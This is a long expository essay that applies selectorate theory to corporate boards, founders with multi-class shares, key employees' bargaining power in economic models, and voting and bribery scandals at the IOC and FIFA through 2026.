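Graham and colleagues used sudden deaths to test whether powerful chief executives (founders, board chairs and those long in the job) deserve their power. If they hold it because of rare ability, investors should regret losing them more than losing less powerful ones. Instead, share prices did about 3% better after a powerful chief executive died than after a less powerful one did. This favours the selectorate view that leaders can be secure without being good at their jobs.

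### Co-opted boards

Researchers usually call a director independent if he has no job at the company and no close tie to its managers. He may still owe his seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, therefore used a simpler measure:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

The measure runs from 0, when the CEO inherited every director, to 1, when every director joined after she took office. It fits selectorate theory better than a count of directors does, because it tracks how much of an inherited coalition a leader has replaced. HP's board after the merger scores at least 0.45, because five of its 11 directors came from Compaq.

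That is about average. Coles and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, around 18,000 firm-years, and found a mean of 0.47. Independent directors held 69% of the seats, but about half of them had arrived after the chief executive.

Their main result is that co-option weakens the normal tendency of companies to replace a chief executive after poor share returns. When co-option rose by one standard deviation, about a third of the board, the link between returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly vanished. The conventional measure of board independence made no clear difference to this link. Dismissals followed performance more closely where more seats were held by independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

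A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option was also associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, with no sign that the executive took on more risk in exchange. Capital investment was 3% higher, which fits the idea of executives building empires under a lenient board, but this result loses statistical significance when controlling for industry instead of each company's fixed characteristics.

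The dismissal estimates contain a complication for selectorate theory. Co-option weakens the link between performance and dismissal, but in the same regression it is associated with *more* forced departures at any realistic share return. Taken literally, this means a chief executive with a co-opted board is less likely to lose her job over results but more likely to lose it overall. Part of this is probably timing, since co-option builds up during a chief executive's term and so tends to be high when she leaves. The measure of dismissal is also crude, because it counts anyone who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. Still, the study is much better evidence that co-opted boards respond less to results than that they keep leaders in office.

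Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because a successful chief executive may earn both a friendly board and a raise. The 2002 exchange rules, which were meant to strengthen boards, offered a partial way around this problem. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to get one, and they generally did so by adding directors. The new directors had all arrived after the chief executive, so the rules raised co-option for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's success. Coles and colleagues report that most of their findings held up in this test.

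Later work is divided on whether co-option does harm. Hasan and Miah (2025) reviewed 30 articles in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. Some link co-opted directors to lower dividends, as selectorate theory would predict for a leader with less need to please the owners. Others link them to misconduct and misstated accounts, which fits poorly with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2004 argument that a secure chief executive has less reason to lie and commit fraud. By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that managers take more risks when one failed project won't end their careers.

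Directors' backgrounds can matter as well as their loyalty. Waseda University's *Boardroom Battles* (2025) describes a study of 2,071 listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013. Once a company had met its profit targets, a strong group of directors with finance backgrounds was associated with higher dividends, and a strong group of former officials with larger charitable donations. Coalitions of the same size can evidently want different "public goods".

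### When one person holds the votes

A chief executive with a co-opted board still depends on other people's votes. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the officers, and Hayden and Bodie note in *Reconstructing the Corporation* that this structure hardly varies between US companies. Each share usually carries one vote, but some companies issue multi-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes, often so that their founders can sell most of the equity and keep control. Several companies that develop AI have multi-class shares.

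A hypothetical company has a billion shares. Its founder and chief executive holds 100 million of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds the rest, with one vote each.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the equity | Votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 million | 10% | 1,000 million | 52.6% |
| Everyone else | 900 million | 90% | 900 million | 47.4% |

If a founder owns a fraction e of the equity, and each of her shares carries k votes while other shares carry one, she has a majority of the votes when ke > 1 − e, or equivalently when e > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, she needs just over 9.1% of the equity. At HP, ten-vote shares would have turned the families' 18% of the votes into 69%, and Walter Hewlett's side could have stopped the merger without persuading any outside investors.

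The founder's directors may still have the legal power to dismiss her as chief executive. But she can vote them out at the next election, or sooner if the company's charter allows it, and elect directors who will reappoint her. Her formal winning coalition has therefore shrunk to herself, and she has no other essential supporters to reward, at least as far as votes go.

A hired chief executive at the same company also has a coalition of one, the founder, but nobody can take her place. He cannot keep her loyal by threatening to replace her, so the loyalty norm does not protect him.

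### Selling, suing and bidding

An obvious objection is that companies are not states. Company leaders face checks that dictators rarely do, because unhappy owners can sell their shares, courts enforce directors' duties, and a rival can buy control.

The HP case illustrates the first two. After losing the vote and the lawsuit, Hewlett could sell his shares, whereas a citizen on the losing side of an election can't sell her citizenship. Sales also push down the share price, which hurts a chief executive who is paid in stock and makes the company cheaper to buy. But selling is a limited check on power, because an opponent who sells also gives up his vote. The court set a trial date five weeks after the contested shareholder meeting and could have ordered a new vote. Directors owe the company good faith, care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue over a breach.

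A central claim of selectorate theory is that supporters stay with a leader because a challenger cannot credibly promise them a place after he wins. A takeover bidder who pays cash for shares doesn't need to make such a promise, because the shareholders who sell don't care who sits on the next board.

Directors care about takeovers because they are likely to lose their seats in one. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, find that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences and so block outside discipline. A leader who captures her board can therefore also weaken the market's check on her.

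All three checks weaken further when one person holds a majority of the votes. In the example above, a bidder could buy all the public's shares, 90% of the company, and still lose every election by 47.4% to 52.6%. Trading among public shareholders doesn't reduce the founder's votes. A court can order a new vote, but the founder would win that as well.

Courts probably lose the least power, because they can still stop a controlling owner from enriching herself at the other shareholders' expense. They are much less useful against a leader who is merely wrong. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, gives boards power that Hayden and Bodie describe as largely unreviewable.

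The founder's own need for money limits her more than her shareholders do. High-vote shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. If hers do, she could sell only about 9 million of her 100 million shares before losing her majority of the votes. She would also lose it if the company issued 100 million new ordinary shares to raise capital or pay for an acquisition, unless investors were willing to buy non-voting shares instead.

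## Key employees as a check on the chief executive: economic research, 1996 to 2013

A founder with a majority of the votes still needs people to do the work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith leave ordinary employees out of the winning coalition, which makes sense where a company can fill a vacancy within weeks. It makes less sense for key employees, the staff whose departure would seriously harm the firm because it cannot replace them in time. Economists have studied the power of such people since the 1990s, mostly to explain wages and the organization of work and rarely to explain who stays in charge.

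### Pay when anyone can leave

Employment contracts seldom bind either side for long, because a worker can quit and a company can usually renegotiate pay. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, therefore looked for wages that neither the company nor any worker could improve by renegotiating. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, restate the rule behind these wages. The company and each worker gain equally from staying together, and if one worker leaves, the company bargains again with everyone who remains.

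Suppose that two engineers produce $12 million a year together, that either would produce $9 million alone, and that the company produces nothing without them. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither has another job to go to. If one left, the company and the other would split $9 million equally, so the company would have $4.5 million. While both stay, the company's profit must exceed $4.5 million by exactly the wage w that each engineer earns:

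12 − 2w − 4.5 = w

Each engineer therefore earns $2.5 million and the company keeps $7 million. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, in millions of dollars:

| Who can do the work | Output with no engineers | With one | With both | Pay per engineer | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither engineer can work without the other | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Each engineer does half | 0 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
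| One engineer can do three-quarters | 0 | 9 | 12 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Either engineer can do everything | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| A machine can do half | 6 | 9 | 12 | 1.5 | 9 |
| A machine can do three-quarters | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | 0.75 | 10.5 |
| A machine can do everything | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Some of these cases are more extreme than the published model allows, because in that model each extra worker adds something, but less than the one before. The splitting rule is the same in every case.

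In this model, engineers who can do each other's jobs earn half as much as engineers who cannot. They still earn something because the company needs one of them and either could leave. Only a machine can take away all their bargaining power, because a machine cannot leave. AI agents may eventually have this effect on research staff. Outside offers raise the engineers' pay by 50 cents for every extra dollar they could earn elsewhere.

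A company can also reduce its employees' bargaining power by hiring more of them. A single engineer who can do everything would earn $6 million. Hiring a second adds nothing to output but cuts the total wage bill to $4 million, because the company no longer depends on one person. Brügemann and colleagues confirm that a company in this position hires more people than it would if its hiring did not affect wages.

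Training has the same effect. In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining* (1996), Stole and Zwiebel apply their model to cross-training, among other decisions. If the company taught two indispensable engineers to do each other's jobs, its profit would rise from $4 million to $8 million without it producing any more. Economists still use the model. In *Endogenous Task Allocation and Intrafirm Bargaining* (2025), Marczak and Beissinger divide production into tasks for capital and labour, and show that the technology of those tasks affects how much companies overhire.

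Stole and Zwiebel also described a game in which the company bargains with its workers one at a time, and wrongly believed that it led to equal pay. Brügemann and colleagues show that the workers who bargain early do better. If the first engineer wins an extra dollar, there is less left for the second to bargain over, so the raise costs the company less than a dollar and the company resists it less. In the $9 million case, the first engineer would get $3.75 million and the second about $1.9 million. The split is still equal if a worker who rejects the company's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue, and Stole and Zwiebel's argument from renegotiation also still supports an equal split.

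### Access to what the company cannot do without

The engineers' power in this example depends on skills that somebody first had to let them acquire. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a company gives people power by letting them work with its critical resources, such as a machine, an idea or a person with rare talent. Earlier theories had concentrated on who owns the assets. An employee who owns none of them can still make herself valuable by specializing in a resource she has access to, and she has power because she can then withdraw her skills.

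Rajan and Zingales think access can motivate people better than ownership does. An owner has power whether or not she does anything useful with the asset, while an employee with access gains power only if she makes the right investment in her own skills. Ownership can also discourage people from specializing.

The advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi is a well-known example of power without ownership. When Maurice Saatchi left in the mid-1990s, many key executives and some important clients followed him. The shareholders still owned the agency, but they had lost a sizeable part of what they thought they owned.

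A chief executive can choose who becomes powerful by deciding who gets access to critical systems, much as a political leader chooses her coalition. But that power is harder to take back. A political leader can dismiss a supporter and give the post to somebody else, whereas an engineer who has spent five years with a critical system keeps her knowledge of it. If that knowledge is worth little at any other company, the engineer and the company depend on each other.

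### The chief executive who needs a successor

Key employees may also influence how a company is run without asking for anything. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2010; published in a journal in 2011) describes a hypothetical company whose chief executive is about to retire and cares only about what he can take with him. A younger manager who works under him will succeed him. At first, the shareholders have no power.

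The steps are as follows:

1. The chief executive commits himself to leaving a certain amount of capital in the company.
2. The manager sees this and decides how hard to work at learning the business.
3. The company earns its cash for the year. He takes everything he has not committed.
4. He retires, she takes over, and she hires a manager of her own.

An invented example shows why a chief executive might invest in the company's future even if he doesn't care what happens after he leaves. The company will earn $60 million this year if the manager does the minimum and $100 million if she works hard, which she will do only if she expects to gain more than $5 million from it. If he plans to strip the company, she does the minimum and he leaves with $60 million. If he instead spends $20 million on equipment that she will inherit, and she expects it to bring her more than $5 million, she works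 hard and he leaves with $80 million.

In the general version, C is this year's cash, s is the manager's effort and k is the capital he leaves. He invests until

(dC/ds) × (ds/dk) = 1

which means until another dollar of investment raises this year's cash by only a dollar. The second term is positive only if effort and capital are complements, so that what she learns is worth more to her in a better-equipped company.

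The mechanism fails in several situations. If the manager's effort added only $15 million, the chief executive would do better to take his $60 million and invest nothing. It also fails if the manager's side of the business produces nearly all the cash, because what she learns will then be of little use in the top job. If she could sell her skills elsewhere for a good price, she would work hard whatever he did, and he could take the full $100 million. The same would happen if he could pay her for her effort. If the company could hire an equally good chief executive on the open market, she would expect little reward from promotion and stop trying. Finally, the mechanism fails if she cannot see that he is investing the money.

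Acharya and colleagues call her response an "uncoordinated, even implicit, strike". Nobody organizes it or complains to the board. It limits what the chief executive does with the company but never threatens his job, since he retires on schedule whatever happens. In selectorate terms, he provides a public good because one subordinate he cannot replace would otherwise do less.

In a later version of the model, shareholders' only right is to seize the company's assets at some cost. The chief executive gives them just enough to prevent this, at first by investing, which also motivates the manager who will succeed him. But a larger stock of capital lets shareholders demand more from her once she takes over, so when further investment would make her worse off, he pays dividends instead. He therefore starts paying dividends because investment no longer rewards the staff, whereas a leader in selectorate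 theory pays them to win supporters.

This chief executive would liquidate the company at once if he faced pressure only from shareholders, and would invest too little if he faced it only from the manager. In Acharya and colleagues' numerical example, selling shares to the public immediately raises the company's capital almost fourfold, even if shareholders could recover only half the value of the assets they seized.

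The evidence for the model concerns its assumptions, not its predictions. In S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2008, the other top executives were on average four years younger than the chief executive, and almost 80% of new chief executives came from among them. This shows that many top executives have a future in the company to protect. But the model assumes a manager who has half her career ahead of her and is certain to become chief executive. Four years is a small gap by comparison, and in real companies several executives compete for the post.

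### Executives the chief executive did not hire

Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, studied whether subordinates affect company results. They define independent executives as those who joined the company before the current chief executive took office, and measure their share of the top team. This applies the idea behind Coles and colleagues' measure of co-opted boards to the people who report to the chief executive. A chief executive has to work with these people every day, whereas directors meet a few times a year.

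Companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. Both results held after controlling for board independence. strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives* reports that the study covered about 1,850 of the largest US companies a year from 1992 to 2009, and that having fewer independent executives lowered annual return on assets by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. Four years after an acquisition worth more than $300 million, companies with few independent executives had lost about 45% of their shareholders' value, compared with 16% at companies with more of them.

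Landier, Sraer and Thesmar explained their method in an earlier draft, *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2006), which used 11,179 firm-years from 1992 to 2002. They measured the share of executives who arrived after the chief executive. This share rises automatically the longer she stays, and it also rises when she comes from outside or replaces the team in her first year. They removed these effects, which together explained 71% of the variation, and studied what remained. The measure is very noisy because in 4,307 of the firm-years they knew the start date of only one executive besides the chief executive. Noise of this kind usually makes a real effect look smaller.

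The draft's estimate for profitability was larger, about 1.5 percentage points for a change of one standard deviation. Its figures for acquisitions were less dramatic, with losses of almost 30% against 15%, and they depended on the method. When the researchers instead tracked portfolios of recent acquirers month by month, companies with many independent executives gained about 0.5% a month more than a standard pricing model predicted, and the others roughly matched it. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap between the two groups than for a loss in either.

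Companies with few independent executives did not make more or larger acquisitions than others, so independent executives evidently don't stop a chief executive from buying companies. They may steer her towards better deals or carry them out better.

Cause and effect could run the other way if failing companies replace their executives, or if the best-informed executives leave before bad results become public. Landier and colleagues checked both possibilities in the draft. Changes in the top team came before changes in profitability, not after them, and the result held when they controlled for recent departures. They admit they have no "smoking gun". A chief executive who dislikes disagreement might both hire her friends and overpay for acquisitions, without the first causing the second.

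Their preferred explanation resembles Acharya and colleagues' quiet strike. An executive who thinks a plan is bad puts less effort into it, and a chief executive who expects this chooses better plans. But the study has no data on effort or threats to resign. It also covers only some of the best-paid people in each company, most of whom Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would count as members of the coalition. The study is good evidence that it matters who chose those members, but it provides little evidence about engineers three levels down.

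### Where the theories part

In all of these models, as in selectorate theory, a person's reward depends on how easily she can be replaced, a leader does no more for others than she has to, and the leader benefits from having more candidates for each position.

Selectorate theory and the economists' models differ on what power a leader's supporters have over her. Selectorate theory is about choosing a leader, so it treats supporters as interchangeable sources of votes or backing, who can threaten her only by backing a rival. In the economists' models, people differ in what they can contribute, and they can have bargaining power even when there is no rival. A chief executive with complete formal control could still have to share the profits with two engineers whose contributions she needs. Those engineers would get money but no say over who should lead the company, unless they were willing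 to use their bargaining power to get one.

The theories also explain loyalty differently. In the selectorate model, supporters stay loyal because they fear a successor, whereas the manager in Acharya and colleagues' model works hard because she expects to become the successor. Patience therefore lets the leader spend less to keep supporters in the selectorate model, but in the internal-governance model it makes managers care more about what they will inherit, so the chief executive leaves more behind.

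In Acharya and colleagues' data for 1993 to 2000, the previous year's top executives stayed another 3.1 years on average after a new chief executive took over. If most of the old team lasted that long, losing a leader harmed them less than the loyalty norm implies. The figure isn't decisive, because most new leaders were insiders who may have kept their own allies, and nobody knows how many executives had helped to bring about the change.

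### When a threat to leave is credible

A chief executive can ignore her employees' threats to quit if quitting would hurt them too. In Stole and Zwiebel's model it always would, because the company and each worker gain equally from staying together. An engineer who quits therefore loses exactly as much as the company does. She has already used her bargaining power to raise her pay, and would have to give up that pay to get anything else.

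Coordination matters most for employees who can replace each other. If either of two engineers can do all the work, the company loses $2 million when one leaves and $8 million when both do, while the two engineers together give up only $4 million by leaving. If neither can work without the other, losing one costs the company as much as losing both. A few indispensable researchers could therefore put pressure on a chief executive by themselves, but a large staff of good, replaceable engineers has to act together.

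Acting together is difficult because each person would like the others to take the risk. If a company would give in only after 60 of its 100 engineers had resigned, the first 59 would lose their jobs for nothing if the sixtieth changed her mind. A public letter, like the one OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, reduces this danger because everyone can see how many have signed before anyone resigns. A slowdown like the one Acharya and colleagues describe needs no coordination, but it is a poor way to make a specific demand.

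Technology companies often grant employees stock that vests, or becomes fully theirs, over about four years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. This discourages people from leaving at first, but it can speed up a walkout that has already begun. Suppose an engineer has $3 million of unvested stock, and a rival company offers her the same salary plus $2 million to compensate for the stock she would forfeit. If her colleagues stay and the share price holds, moving costs her $1 million. If so many of them leave that the price halves, her stock is worth $1.5 million and she gains $500,000 by moving. She comes out ahead once the price has fallen by more than a third.

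The outside offer matters just as much in this example, since without it she would never gain by leaving. An employer willing to hire the whole group also solves much of the coordination problem, because nobody has to fear being left without a job. But Acharya and colleagues suggest that as bankers found it easier to change firms before the 2008 financial crisis, they cared less about the future of their own firms and so became less willing to restrain reckless colleagues. They don't test the idea. If it is right, the employees who can most easily threaten to leave may also have the least reason to care how the company is run.

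The law limits some threats more than others. Most US employees can quit at any time, but a non-compete agreement may bar them from joining a rival. California enforces almost none of these agreements, while many other states enforce them within limits. Trade-secret law applies nationwide, so an engineer can take her general skills to a competitor but not the company's code. Executives have less freedom than their staff because they owe the company loyalty while in office. An executive who recruits colleagues for a rival before resigning risks a lawsuit. In Britain, long notice periods can keep senior employees away from a competitor for months.

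Such a delay gives the company time to find replacements. Wolinsky (2000), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non‐binding Employment Contracts*, studied workers who bargain individually with a company that has repeated opportunities to replace them, and found that they have some bargaining power even without a union. Their power at any moment depends on how long the company would have to operate without them. A chief executive who has survived one threat can use the time before the next to hire, cross-train and automate.

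## Sports federations: the Olympic committee and FIFA, 1998 to 2026

Key employees can pressure a leader, but hardly any of them can vote on who leads. In a company it is also hard to tell how many supporters a chief executive needs. Sports federations are easier to study because their rules set who votes and the majority required. The best-known cases are the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which runs the Olympic Games, and FIFA, the world governing body of football.

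The IOC has about a hundred individual members, who elect its president, choose the Olympic hosts and elect new members, so this selectorate picks its own successors. FIFA's members are 211 national football associations. Its statutes (FIFA, 2024) give each association one vote at an annual congress, which elects the president for a four-year term and now also chooses the World Cup hosts.

| Decision | Voters (S) | Votes needed (W) | W/S |
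|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the 2002 Winter Olympics, 1995 | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Hosts of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, 2010 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| IOC president, 2025 | 97 | 49 | 51% |
| FIFA president, two candidates | 211 | 106 | 50% |
| FIFA president, first ballot with three or more candidates | 211 | 141 | 67% |
| World Cup host, present rules | 211 | 106 | 50% |

The rows with 211 voters assume that every association attends and casts a valid vote.

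The size of W determines whether private or public goods are the better way to win support, while W as a share of S determines how much the leader has to hand over to keep it. Any majority vote between two candidates puts that share at about one half, whether 22 people vote or 22 million. Under the simplified payout formula with d = 0.9, the leader then has to hand over about 18% of R, compared with a minimum of 10%. The number of votes needed for a simple majority ranges from 12 to 106 in these cases.

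Host decisions fit the theory only loosely, because they don't choose a leader. A bidder needs a majority only once, and nobody has to stay loyal afterwards. Host decisions are therefore a fairly clean test of the effect of the number of votes needed, separate from the effect of loyalty.

### The price of an Olympic vote

Salt Lake City won the 2002 Winter Games on the first ballot in June 1995, with 54 votes to 35 for its three rivals combined. *Corruption in the Bidding, Construction, and Organization of Mega-Events* (Matheson, Schwab and Koval, 2017) recounts the scandal, which began in November 1998 when a local television station reported on a letter showing that the organizing committee was paying the university fees of an IOC member's daughter. The letter was apparently forged, but the committee had made the payments. It had given 13 people "scholarships" worth almost $400,000 in total,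 and at least six were close relatives of IOC members. It also paid for medical treatment. One member received $7,000 on behalf of a nonexistent daughter, whose first name he had made from his own initials.

An IOC inquiry found that Salt Lake City's bidders had given 14 members close to $400,000 in improper benefits, according to Sports Illustrated's *Breaking point* (1999). The inquiry's chairman, Richard Pound, refused to call them bribes. Ten members were expelled or resigned, and the expulsions were the IOC's first, according to EBSCO's *Salt Lake City Olympics bid scandal*. The IOC also introduced limits on gifts. Prosecutors charged the two leaders of the bid with bribery, but both were acquitted in 2003.

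The benefits may not have changed the result. If all 14 members voted for Salt Lake City but would have backed a rival without the benefits, the city would still have had 40 votes. That is five short of a first-ballot win but more than any rival was likely to have.

In a 2011 talk about *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the two federations to illustrate how a larger W makes bribery less attractive. Smith said that a World Cup bidder needed 12 votes, which cost about $800,000 each if a BBC programme was right. An Olympic bidder needed about 55 votes and paid $200,000 each. The totals are about $9.6 million for the World Cup and $11 million for the Olympics, roughly as if each bidder had divided the same budget among the voters it needed.

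The numbers behind this neat result are weak. The benefits that the IOC inquiry found at Salt Lake City average about $29,000 per member, a seventh of Smith's figure. Smith also said that FIFA's executive committee chose the president, when the congress did. He therefore put the coalition at 12 when it was more than a hundred, an error that matters a good deal because the theory is about the size of coalitions.

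### Twelve votes for a World Cup

In December 2010, FIFA's executive committee chose Russia to host the 2018 World Cup and Qatar to host the 2022 World Cup. Only 22 of the committee's 24 members voted. FIFA had barred the other two, Amos Adamu and Reynald Temarii, from voting after *Sunday Times* reporters posing as businesspeople offered them bribes and reported that both agreed. Temarii disputes the allegations.

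FIFA had decided to hold both votes at once because it feared sponsors would use the financial crisis to pay less if future venues were uncertain. It had also reserved 2018 for Europe, so a European bidder and a non-European one were not competitors and could offer each other their committee members' votes. With W at 12, a single vote was worth a great deal. Newspapers reported such a deal between Qatar and the joint bid of Spain and Portugal, but an inquiry by Michael Garcia and Cornel Borbély of FIFA's ethics committee found no conclusive evidence of it. Sepp Blatter, then FIFA's president, later admitted that votes had been traded, according to a University of Colorado page.

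The evidence on gifts and bribes is similarly mixed. The emir of Qatar met at least three committee members in January 2010, and a consultant to the bid told the inquiry that the emir gives a gift to everyone he meets on his travels. Matheson and colleagues think the gifts almost certainly broke FIFA's rules, but they know of no proof that anyone exchanged them for votes. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *From the World Cup to the Olympics* (2022), the US Justice Department alleges that representatives of Qatar bribed three South American officials to win the final round against the United States, and that Russia also paid for votes. Qatar won the final round 14–8. If the allegation is true and the three officials would otherwise have voted for the United States, the round would have been tied 11–11 without the bribes.

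In May 2015, Swiss police arrested seven senior football officials at a Zurich hotel at dawn, as The New York Review of Books describes. The United States charged 41 people and companies that year. Prosecutors alleged more than $200 million in bribes and kickbacks, chiefly for marketing and broadcasting contracts, but some of the allegations concerned votes on World Cup hosts. Chuck Blazer, an American official who had become an informant, admitted helping to arrange a bribe connected with the 1998 World Cup. Prosecutors also said that $10 million from South Africa's organizers had bought votes for the 2010 tournament.

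Two days after the arrests, the associations re-elected Blatter. Within the week, he announced that he would step down. He was still in office in October, when four large sponsors, including Coca-Cola and Visa, called on him to leave. His majority gave him little protection against the hold-up power of the prosecutors and sponsors, who had no vote at FIFA.

### From 22 voters to 211

FIFA then let its congress choose World Cup hosts. All its members could vote on the host of the 2026 men's tournament. In May 2021 the congress also took over the choice of women's hosts from the council, which had replaced the executive committee, according to Inside World Football's *FIFA tweaks its statutes on Women’s World Cup bidding and key committees*. Smith had proposed something similar in 2011. He argued that if 600 people voted, a bidder would have to bribe 300 of them, and that if 2,000 Olympic medallists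 chose the Olympic host, a bidder would do better to send them a brochure about its facilities.

After the reform, the number of voters did not show how much choice they had. In 2023 and 2024 Infantino negotiated a compromise that left Saudi Arabia as the only candidate for the 2034 men's World Cup. He apparently settled it in private with the bureau of the council, according to *The 'legal bribery' and duality of Gianni Infantino's FIFA*, a Yahoo Sports report syndicated by Action News Jax. The congress then approved the choice by applause, and only Norway among the 211 associations expressed concern.

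The bureau has at most seven members: the president and the heads of the six continental confederations. Four votes are therefore a majority. The congress could still formally refuse, but its 211 associations had little to decide when there was only one candidate. Increasing W does little good if a much smaller group decides what goes to the vote. IOC members now also vote on one proposed host at a time, as they did for Brisbane in 2021 and for the French Alps and Salt Lake City in 2024.

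FIFA expanded its council from 24 seats to 37 to broaden participation, but the change may have strengthened the president. One person familiar with the council's workings told Yahoo Sports that opponents now find it harder to organize. The statutes require the full council to ratify the bureau's decisions, and it reportedly does so with little dissent.

### Why a president who needs 106 votes can rely on patronage

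Selectorate theory implies that a president who needs the support of half of all the voters should be insecure and should govern for the benefit of nearly everyone. Critics say FIFA does not work this way. João Havelange was president for 24 years and Blatter for 17, and Infantino won unopposed in 2019 and 2023. Joseph Weiler, a former member of FIFA's governance committee, calls the way Infantino keeps his voters content "legal bribery".

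Most academic explanations do not use selectorate theory. Richau, Emrich and Follert (2019), in *Quid Pro Quo!*, call FIFA a political machine, meaning an organization run less on principle than to keep its leaders in office and distribute income to its supporters. They distinguish payments set by fixed rules, such as prize money, from discretionary ones, such as project grants, and argue that presidents use the discretionary money to win votes. In their account, the president satisfies just enough members to stay in office, much like the leader in selectorate theory. But his supporters keep backing him because he controls the money and they can't leave FIFA without giving up the World Cup. The argument does not depend on what a successor might do to them. Richau and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal.

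*Collective Decision-making* (Follert, Richau and colleagues, 2020) applies a model of voting rules by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In the model, requiring a larger majority protects members from decisions that would harm them, but makes agreement slower and more expensive. The model helps to decide which rules members should want, whereas selectorate theory predicts how a leader behaves under existing rules.

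*The FIFA Scandal and the Distorted Influence of Small States* concentrates on officials, and argues that those from Switzerland, Qatar, and Trinidad and Tobago regularly outmanoeuvred their counterparts from more powerful countries. This argument also resembles selectorate theory, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are the only writers here who apply the theory itself.

The puzzle is smaller if W is treated as a number of people rather than a share of the selectorate. The $9.6 million in Smith's World Cup example would give 106 voters about $91,000 each, but would give only 27 cents each to the 35 million voters who, by his estimate, can elect a US president. A coalition of 106 is half of the selectorate, but small enough for a candidate to know every member personally and offer each one something worth having.

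There is some evidence that Mohamed Bin Hammam, a Qatari member of FIFA's executive committee, tried to buy the FIFA presidency. He paid African football officials sums of $10,000 to $50,000 and gave $1.2 million to Jack Warner, a FIFA vice-president. Garcia and Borbély concluded that the payments were meant to win him the presidency, and Matheson and colleagues find their evidence convincing. Newspapers instead took the payments as proof that Qatar had bought the World Cup.

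The effective number might be even smaller if confederation presidents could control how their members vote. Europe has 55 votes, Africa 54, Asia 46, North and Central America and the Caribbean 35, Oceania 11 and South America 10. Europe and Africa together have 109 of the 211 votes, so their two presidents would be enough for a majority. But members do not always follow their confederation. In August 2026 several associations openly rejected their own confederation's opposition to Infantino (Chicken, *Four more nations come out in support of Gianni Infantino*, 2026).

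The voters are officials, and players, clubs and supporters have no vote, so a benefit that reaches all 211 associations can still be private from the point of view of everyone else in football. A seat on the council pays $250,000 a year for attending a few meetings, which is trivial next to an association's grant but may matter more to the official who casts the association's vote. This explains why FIFA might neglect fans, but not why the officials so rarely use their power to replace the president.

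### Development grants as public or private goods

The largest payments are harder to classify. Infantino campaigned in 2016 on a promise to give every association $5 million over four years. For 2023 to 2026, each association's basic entitlement was $8 million, or about $1.7 billion for all 211. Montserrat, a Caribbean territory of 4,400 people, received $8.9 million from the first two rounds of the programme, around $2,000 per inhabitant, while China received $7.9 million. Washington Monthly's *One palm tree one vote* (2015) compares the smallest associations to rotten boroughs, the nearly empty English constituencies that once sent members to Parliament.

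But equal payments, like a company's dividends, are closer to public goods in the theory's sense. If Infantino gave the $1.7 billion only to the 106 associations he needs, each would get about $16 million instead of $8 million. That would be hard, because FIFA elects its president by secret ballot, so he cannot be sure who voted for him.

FIFA also attaches conditions to the money. Of the $8 million, $3 million is for projects that its staff or development committee must approve, and another $2.4 million depends on criteria such as running competitions for both men and women. Most associations received less than their full entitlement between 2016 and 2022, though all received at least 55%. FIFA says it audits every association each year, and it had suspended or restricted funding for 14 of them by May 2025. Infantino argues that 70% of associations would have no football without the money.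 He may be exaggerating, but poorer associations do have greater needs, and a president could favour them for honest reasons.

However, the power to refuse a project can be used to punish disloyalty as well as to prevent theft. One test is whether associations that oppose the president win fewer approvals or lose their funding more often. FIFA doesn't publish the audits and the ballot is secret, so outsiders can make this comparison only for associations that oppose him in public.

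The secret ballot should also make it easy to desert a president, but only if somebody stands against him. A candidate needs written declarations of support from at least five associations, delivered to FIFA's own secretariat four months before the congress. If there is only one candidate, the congress can elect him by acclamation, without a secret ballot. Miguel Maduro, who lost his post as chairman of the governance committee after it blocked a Russian minister from the council, says many people want reform but are afraid to speak. That fear probably explains the uncontested elections better than the loyalty norm does, since with W/S at one half a defector would have an even chance of a place in the next coalition.

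Some critics would give the most successful football countries more votes. SPERI's *Reforming FIFA* suggests this because officials can easily buy the votes of small associations. Selectorate theory gives a reason for caution, because if a few large associations held most of the votes, a president would need fewer supporters and could afford to pay each of them more.

### The 2026 crisis and the March 2027 election

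Infantino told the congress on 30 April 2026 that he would stand again, and FIFA (2026) announced the same day that its development spending would reach a new high. After the World Cup that summer, he tried to sell private investors a stake in FIFA Forward Enterprise, an entity that would hold rights to the tournament and other competitions.

The plan turned much of the selectorate against him. Sports Illustrated's *How Do FIFA Presidential Elections Work?* reports that UEFA, the European confederation, attacked him over it, and that England and Wales were among the associations that withdrew their support. It also reports that the Asian and the North and Central American confederations opposed the plan. Together, the three confederations have 136 of the 211 votes. FIFA dropped the plan.

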